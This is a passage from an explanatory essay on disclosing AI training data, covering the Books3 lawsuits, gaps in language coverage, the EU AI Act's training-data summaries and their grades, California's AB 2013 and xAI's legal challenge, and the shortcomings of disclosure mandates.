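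The public records then helped authors decide whom to sue. According to Knowing Machines' *Huckabee v. Meta*, a group of religious authors sued Meta, Microsoft, Bloomberg and EleutherAI over Books3, and their complaint quoted EleutherAI's own description of where the books had come from. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Hit With Copyright Class Action Over Pirated Books Dataset* (2025) reports that Apple had disclosed using a dataset called RedPajama, and that Hugging Face had noted on its site that RedPajama included Books3. Together, these disclosures gave authors grounds for a complaint against Apple.

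A company lawyer might reasonably conclude from this that publishing less is safer. Suppose a truthful record would raise the chance of a $50 million lawsuit from 20% to 60%. Publishing it would cost the company an average of $20 million and bring little in return. A company that had permission for all its data would face almost no extra risk. Companies therefore have the most reason to stay silent about the datasets that outsiders most need to know about.

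Not disclosing a dataset's sources has risks too, because courts can force companies to hand over internal documents. Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say* (2025) reports authors' allegations that Meta had used LibGen, another library of pirated books, and that an employee admitted removing copyright information from it. The authors say the removal was an attempt to hide infringement. Such an attempt could look worse in court than an honest datasheet.

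What companies are liable for also matters. Jewitt and colleagues describe a case against Anthropic in which a federal court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026. The company's legal problem was how it got the books, so keeping no record wouldn't have made its conduct lawful, though it might have made the conduct harder to discover. A small company that nobody thinks worth suing may never have to disclose its records.

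Openness had some benefits. Developers could remove Books3 from their copies of The Pile because the datasheet listed it. In 2023, a Danish group representing rights holders forced the withdrawal of Books3, which would have been much harder if nobody had known what Books3 contained. But most of these benefits went to people other than EleutherAI, and EleutherAI was sued.

### Whether buyers will reward a good record

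If buyers preferred documented data, companies would have a reason to keep records. Those with nothing to hide would publish them, and buyers would start to suspect the rest. Jewitt and colleagues advise developers to treat a model's failure to declare its training data as a warning sign. That is sensible, but only about 7% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data, so a developer who rejected all the others would have far fewer to choose from.

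Large companies that buy data directly from suppliers have more bargaining power. The Data & Trust Alliance, a consortium of big businesses, has written provenance standards for such purchases. Jotup's *Leading Corporations Introduce Data Provenance Standards* lists the eight original headings as source, legal rights, privacy and protection, generation date, data type, generation method, intended use and restrictions, and lineage. A buyer could require a supplier to complete all eight before signing a contract. The two companies could keep this record private, which would make suppliers more willing to be frank but wouldn't help people find out that their data is included.

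Cybersecurity Dive reports that 19 members of the Data & Trust Alliance, including IBM, Mastercard, Pfizer and Walmart, wrote the first full version of its Data Provenance Standards, published in July 2024. The standards body OASIS Open announced a committee to develop them further in *OASIS to Advance Global Adoption of Data & Trust Alliance's Data Provenance Standards* (2025), with Cisco, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Red Hat as sponsors.

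These companies' support is a good sign, but there is little evidence that anyone uses the standards routinely. An article from the CDP Institute, which covers customer data systems, describes them as "still in the early days of adoption". When the committee was launched, the alliance's director said it would help "bridge the gap between standards and implementation". The committee also aims to demonstrate a clear financial return, which suggests that many companies still need persuading. A useful test would be whether any buyer has turned down a dataset, or paid less for it, because its record was incomplete.

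Regulators can change the incentives more directly, and some laws now require developers to publish a summary of their training data. If someone checks the summaries, a legal duty removes the disadvantage of being the only company in a market to disclose its data honestly.

Another way to make it easier to be honest about sources is to avoid questionable data, because a dataset's creators then have little to fear from publishing where it came from. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents eight terabytes of text that is in the public domain or openly licensed. For books from one online directory, its creators checked the books themselves as well as the directory's licence labels, and kept only those with an explicit open-licence statement in their pages.

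### What provenance adds to fairness

The Common Pile also includes only English books from the same directory, so that part of the collection is well licensed but leaves out every other language. Provenance records can help researchers measure such gaps.

Mahari and colleagues used their records to estimate how well the 1,858 text datasets cover the languages of each country. For every language, they multiplied the share of the country's people who speak it by the number of datasets that contain it, then added up the results:

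country's score = sum over languages of (share of people who speak it × number of datasets containing it)

English-speaking and Western European countries scored highest, and much of Asia, Africa and South America scored very low. Even the low scores may overstate how well a country's people are represented. For example, if 90% of people in a country speak a language found in 10 datasets, and 20% speak English, found in 1,000, the country scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.2 × 1,000 = 209. English contributes 200 of that, but the 80% who don't speak English are hardly represented. Mahari and colleagues add that when a language of the Global South appears, the text and dialect usually come from North America or Europe.

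In the later audit of text, speech and video, Longpre and colleagues found that the number of languages and countries covered has risen steadily, to more than 600 languages and 67 countries. But the data is still about as concentrated as it was in 2013. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every country has an equal share and close to 1 when one country has nearly everything. For the countries where dataset creators are based, it was 0.92 for text, 0.86 for speech and 0.74 for video.

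The two findings are compatible because the number of languages can grow while English's share stays the same. A catalogue with 90 English datasets and one in each of ten other languages covers 11 languages. If it adds 90 more English datasets and one in each of ten new languages, it covers 21 languages, but 90% of its datasets are still in English.

Organisations in North America and Europe created 93% of the text and about 60% of the speech and video, while those in Africa and South America created less than 0.2% of each. These figures classify data by where its creators are based, so a collection of Yoruba speech made at an American university would count as American. The creators matter because they choose what to collect and which labels to use, but finding out who is represented in the data would require a count of the speakers.

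Consent is also a fairness issue in itself. Writers whose books were included in BookCorpus without their consent had a legitimate complaint, whether or not any model treated them badly. A community recorded without permission may also be less willing to help the next team, which would then have even less of that community's data.

A dataset's history can't show how a model trained on it treats people. Bandy and Vincent found that BookCorpus includes a romance novel tagged "alpha male" and "submissive female", and suggest that such books could contribute to gender bias in language models. This is a good reason to test a model trained on BookCorpus, but they didn't run such a test.

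The same is true of the invented voice assistant. Suppose the university and its speakers give permission, and the company keeps all 10,000 clips. Its provenance record would then be accurate, showing that 12% of the speakers are Nigerian and that they have agreed to commercial use. The assistant might still misunderstand Nigerian speakers twice as often as it misunderstands British speakers, perhaps because the Nigerian recordings are noisier. The company would have to test it on both groups to find out.

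## What companies disclose when the law requires it

Companies have little reason to disclose an awkward data history voluntarily. The European Union (EU) and California now require AI developers to describe their training data publicly, and most large developers have published something. The EU has also written stricter rules for systems used in decisions about people, but has postponed them until at least December 2027.

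### The EU's rules for high-risk systems

The most demanding data rules in the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, cover high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide who gets credit. Under Article 10, the provider of such a system, usually the company that developed it, must use data that is relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, given the system's purpose. It must also look for biases that could lead to discrimination, take steps to prevent or reduce them, and identify gaps in the data.

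Article 10 goes further than a datasheet or the Microsoft checklist. The invented skin-lesion team could complete either of those honestly and still launch, but under Article 10 it would have to be able to show that its data was representative enough of the patients the system was meant to serve. How representative the data must be is open to argument. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, say that words like "sufficiently" make the requirement difficult, though not impossible, to apply.

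Annex IV of the Act requires the provider's technical documentation to include "datasheets" on the training data. These must cover the data's provenance and main characteristics, and how it was obtained, selected, labelled and cleaned. European law now includes the idea that Gebru and colleagues borrowed from electronics, though without their 50 or so questions. The provider must show this documentation to regulators on request but doesn't have to publish it. Customers get instructions for use, which should include relevant information about the training data and, where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups.

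These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the law's aim as simplifying the Act and reducing the burden on companies. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products. Until the duties apply, nobody can find out how companies comply with them, and they are the part of the Act that matters most for fairness.

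The Omnibus may still help teams that want to test for unfairness. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus extends the legal basis for processing certain personal data to detect bias. Privacy rules often hindered such tests for the teams in the fairness-testing workshops.

### The public summary for general-purpose models

A separate rule, Article 53(1)(d), requires providers of general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, published a template for the summary on 24 July 2025.

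The template is a six-page form in three parts. In the first, the provider identifies itself and the model and gives the types and approximate size of the data. In the second, it describes its data sources, including public datasets, licensed data, websites it has crawled, data from its own users and synthetic data. In the third, it explains how it respected copyright owners' objections and removed illegal content.

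The Commission had mainly copyright and privacy in mind, but the campaign group Open Future says in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the notice accompanying the template also names anti-discrimination among the interests the summary should serve. Open Future had proposed precise figures for the size and composition of datasets, and complains that the AI Office settled for broad ranges. Readers can learn from a range that a model was trained on a lot of text, but not whether the text included a particular language, such as Yoruba.

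The duty to publish began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and providers of older ones have until 2 August 2027. The AI Office could not enforce the rule until August 2026, so companies faced no penalty for the first year. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

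### Grades for the first five summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026), looked at what companies did in the first months of 2026. They turned the template into 242 small checks, such as whether the provider gave its name and whether it gave contact details. They scored each check 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplied the score by a weight for the check's importance. The results produce one grade for transparency (whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct) and another for usefulness (whether people can find and understand it).

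By January 2026, the researchers had found four summaries. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although several of these companies had released new models since the duty began. The researchers also graded a Microsoft document, posted with the Phi-4 model, that resembled the template but wasn't labelled as a legal summary.

| Model | Provider | Transparency | Usefulness |
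|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Microsoft's document was missing whole sections. Asked whether it had used a certain kind of data, the company wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Its low grade may be a little harsh if Microsoft never meant the document to satisfy the Act.

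The summary for Bielik, a Polish model, is the most interesting one for fairness. In an optional comments field, SpeakLeash described the regions and languages its data came from and mentioned that the data included Wikipedia pages in Silesian and Kashubian, two languages spoken by minorities in Poland. A Kashubian speaker could learn from this that the model was trained on at least some Kashubian text.

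The grades measure how well a provider filled in the form. They don't measure whether the answers were true, since the assessors had only the documents, or whether the data was any good. Bria AI did well partly because it says it trains only on licensed data, which requires little disclosure, and providers lose no points on questions that don't apply to them. One person scored each summary and a second checked the scores, so their lack of disagreement is weak evidence that others would agree with them. Blankvoort and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't involve the summaries' intended users, such as copyright owners.

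### After enforcement began

The big companies eventually published summaries. Blankvoort and Pandit's research group counted 39 in AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), which appeared five days after the AI Office gained its powers. By early December, the tally in AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* had reached 80 summaries, and the group had graded 64 of them.

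Some of this growth must come from new models and longer searching. But in 2025 OpenAI, Google and Mistral released major models without meaningful summaries, which Open Future's opinion piece *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) criticized at the time. All three have since published some summaries, most likely because fines were approaching.

| Provider | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
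|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A and A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | B+ and A | A+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | 8 | C or C+ | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| Microsoft | 8 | D to C+ | F to C |

Only 15 of the 64 summaries got a B or better for transparency, and most of those came from small or publicly funded developers.

The AI Accountability Lab's August review gives examples of what the others left out. Most providers wrote that they had used Common Crawl but not which version, so readers can't tell which web pages it included. No provider had named specific websites in the template's section for crawled domains. Some answers were noncommittal, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content. Google published one document for a whole family of models, even where it had trained them quite differently. The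 summaries were also hard to find. OpenAI's was on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

The group lists another 46 models that it thinks need a summary but don't have one. It calls this analysis preliminary, and some of the 46 may be variants that another model's summary legally covers. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which would be allowed if Sol were only a modest modification of Luna.

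The AI Accountability Lab accuses most providers of box-ticking, which is harsh but consistent with the grades. As with surgical checklists in Ontario, the requirement may have changed little apart from the reporting itself.

Borak reported in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (2026) that the AI Office was expected to deal with safety and security first. The AI Accountability Lab, citing the news site Euractiv, says the office is now investigating the summaries too. However, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*, the office will check only whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, not whether particular content was in the training data. An investigation could therefore produce fuller answers without establishing that they are accurate.

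### What California requires

California's law, AB 2013, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that make generative AI available to Californians, and it covers systems released since the start of 2022, including free ones. The main exemptions are for systems used only for security, flying aircraft or national defence.

Developers must post documentation on their own websites, including a "high-level summary" of their datasets. California's *Civil Code section 3111* lists twelve topics that the summary has to cover:

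- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets further the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which can be a general range
- the types of data points
- whether any of the data is under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate information about consumers
- whether the developer cleaned or modified it, and why
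- when the data was collected
- when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

None of the twelve topics on the list covers bias or which groups of people are in the data. A developer could answer all of them fully without revealing whether the data included older speakers or dark-skinned patients.

Some of the bill's supporters had wanted more. Shen and colleagues trace how the bill changed in the legislature. One committee saw disclosure as a way to reduce bias. The California Labor Federation backed the bill because employers might use AI to hire and evaluate workers, and it wanted biases in the training data exposed. Industry groups objected that the bill was vague and would expose trade secrets. Legislators replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary", allowed ranges in place of exact numbers, and narrowed the law to generative AI.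 The last change probably hurt the Federation's cause most, because a conventional model that scores job applicants doesn't generate content, so the law doesn't require its developer to disclose anything.

Three of the largest developers complied with short documents. OpenAI wrote that it used public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. Google posted a similarly brief statement covering all its generative AI, from Search to YouTube, and acknowledged that its datasets may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic gave the most detail and tried to address every topic, including how it acquired and processed data. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the three documents is specific enough to protect anyone's personal data or copyright, or to lead to better practice. They relied on their own reading rather than a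 scoring system like the one for the EU summaries, but OpenAI's list does seem too general to be useful.

It is unclear whether such a list is legally sufficient. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup asks whether a developer can satisfy the first topic by listing its sources without indicating who supplied each dataset. It says a single summary of all the data arguably goes against the law's purpose.

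### xAI's challenge

xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California in December 2025, three days before the law took effect. xAI argues that the law forces it to disclose trade secrets without compensation, and that making it describe its data violates its right to free speech. It says even a partial list of sources could help rivals decide what data to collect.

California's lawyers reply that the law requires companies to disclose only high-level facts about a product, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

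xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which heard the case on 18 November. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that the court hadn't published a decision by 28 November. The appeal is only about whether to suspend the law for xAI in the meantime, and the main constitutional questions are still open. The law stays in force, and xAI has posted a summary of its own, which names broad groups of data much as OpenAI's does.

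California also told the court that the information would help people judge where a system's biases might come from. It would help somewhat, since someone who learns that a model was trained mostly on web pages can guess at some of its gaps. But none of the twelve topics covers bias, which is odd if bias is one of the state's reasons for the law. At the hearing, one of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. A longer list might help the public more but also be harder to defend in court.

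### Why disclosure laws fall short

Shen and colleagues describe three gaps between what these laws are meant to achieve and what they do. In one, which they call the specification gap, the information a law requires can't achieve the law's stated goal. To show this, they sort disclosure into levels. Here is what each level would reveal about the invented skin-lesion dataset, 4% of which shows dark skin.

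| Level of disclosure | What an outsider gets | What they could learn about the skin images |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: dataset information | Size, types of data, processing | There are about 10,000 images from clinics |
| 1b: supply chain | Who collected the data, where, and under what licence | The clinics are in places where few dark-skinned people live |
| 2a: membership access | A yes or no on whether one item is in the data | A particular patient's photograph was used |
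| 2b: subset access | Some of the records | Roughly 4% show dark skin, if the sample is random |
| 2c: full access | All the records | Exactly 400 show dark skin, if someone can judge skin tone reliably |

The EU summary and AB 2013 stay almost entirely at level 1. Shen and colleagues argue that an auditor who wants to know whether data is representative needs a large random sample or all of it. In the skin example, the sample needn't be huge. An auditor who drew 200 images at random would expect about eight to show dark skin, and could be fairly confident that the true share was below 10%. The auditor would have to choose the sample, though, because the company could pick a flattering one.

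As a middle option, a law could require developers to report each group's share of the data themselves, as they would in a datasheet. Outsiders couldn't check the figures, but a false figure is easier to challenge than a vague sentence, and a regulator could inspect a few datasets to deter false reporting.

Even full access to the training data might not be enough to judge whether a language model is fair. Most web text comes without its author's age, race or dialect, and Bandy and Vincent found no demographic information about BookCorpus's authors even with all the files. Shen and colleagues add that representative data is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair model. A developer can give more weight to examples from a small group during training, and current laws don't require anyone to disclose this. Testing the finished model on different groups would reveal more, but outsiders can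 do this only with models they can use, such as a public chatbot, and not with a bank's lending model.

California's AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it and sets no penalty of its own. The state would probably have to use its general law on unfair competition, under which the penalty is up to $2,500 per violation, compared with €15 million or more in the EU. Private individuals who sued would have to show that they lost money because of the missing disclosure, not the training itself, and couldn't collect penalties. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, wrote in January that the state had not yet enforced the law. According to Popular AI, the state's justice department has requested money to monitor and enforce the disclosure requirement.

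Shen and colleagues compare this with nutrition labels, which many advocates of data disclosure treat as a model. In 1994, the US Food and Drug Administration found in random samples that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped checking labels by random sampling. Vitamin content is easier to check than training data, because anyone can send food to a laboratory, but nobody can reliably work out from a model's output what it was trained on.

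The impact gap remains even if the information is useful and accurate, because people may not be able to act on it. If every capable model was trained on much the same web pages, a customer who dislikes one company's data has no better alternative. Companies may also respond in ways that defeat the purpose. After the US required labels to declare sesame, which can cause dangerous allergic reactions, more products listed it as an ingredient, since companies risked less by declaring too much than too little. Similarly, Google's statement that its data may include copyrighted and personal material is very unlikely to be false but doesn't help anyone make a decision.

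This last argument is a weaker criticism of the laws than the other two, because ordinary customers aren't the only people who read disclosures. Shen and colleagues want disclosures written for journalists, researchers and campaigners, who can explain them to everyone else. The AI Accountability Lab, for example, already does this with its grades.

### A rule written for hospitals

The US health department's HTI-1 rule, completed in December 2023, required more specific disclosure. From the start of 2025, companies that sell certified software for patient records had to give users 31 pieces of information about any predictive tool they supplied with it, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis.

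Several of the 31 cover the kind of facts that AB 2013 leaves out. The vendor had to describe who was included in or excluded from the training data, how well the data represented different demographic groups, and how relevant it was to the place where the hospital would use the tool. It also had to explain what the developer had done to make the tool's output fair. These requirements are close to the questions that experts wanted in the datasheet for health data. Because they concern one tool with a known purpose, they are much easier to answer usefully than questions about a general-purpose model.

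The rule also made the information available to the people using the tool, but a doctor with a patient waiting is unlikely to open a page about training data, and could do little with the information if she did. The hospital staff who choose and configure the software can make better use of it, because they can test the tool on their own patients or switch it off. In December 2025, less than a year after the requirement took effect, the department proposed dropping it as part of a wider effort to cut regulation.

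### Are mandates worth having?

The best argument for mandates is that companies put too few resources into voluntary documentation. Practitioners repeatedly say they get no time for it, but even the prospect of a law can lead a company to hire people. A legal deadline helps whoever is responsible for the document justify the work to a manager. It also appears to have led some companies to comply with the EU's rule after they had ignored it while there was no fine.

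The other clear gain is a common format. The EU's template has let outsiders compare dozens of models question by question, which makes it embarrassing for a rich company to get a D when a small one gets an A. Kieran Maynard has turned some of the summaries' answers into a dataset, with one row for each field. Such work would be much harder in California, where every developer can choose its own format.

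The Swiss AI Initiative and Pleias are also evidence against the complaint that disclosure costs too much, since both have far less money than Google. But they set out to be open from the start, so they presumably had good records to draw on. A company that has trained models for years without tracking its sources would have to spend more. High-risk systems may be more expensive still, because Article 10 can require a provider to collect better data as well as describe what it has.

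Companies have some good reasons to be vague about their data, but these apply much more to a list of sources than to the facts that matter for fairness. A developer may have spent a lot of money finding out which sources improve a model, and a precise list would reveal that knowledge to competitors. Disclosure can also invite copyright lawsuits. But a competitor would learn little of value from knowing what share of a speech dataset comes from people over 70. Where details are sensitive, a company can show them to a regulator in confidence, as the EU's rules for high-risk systems will require.
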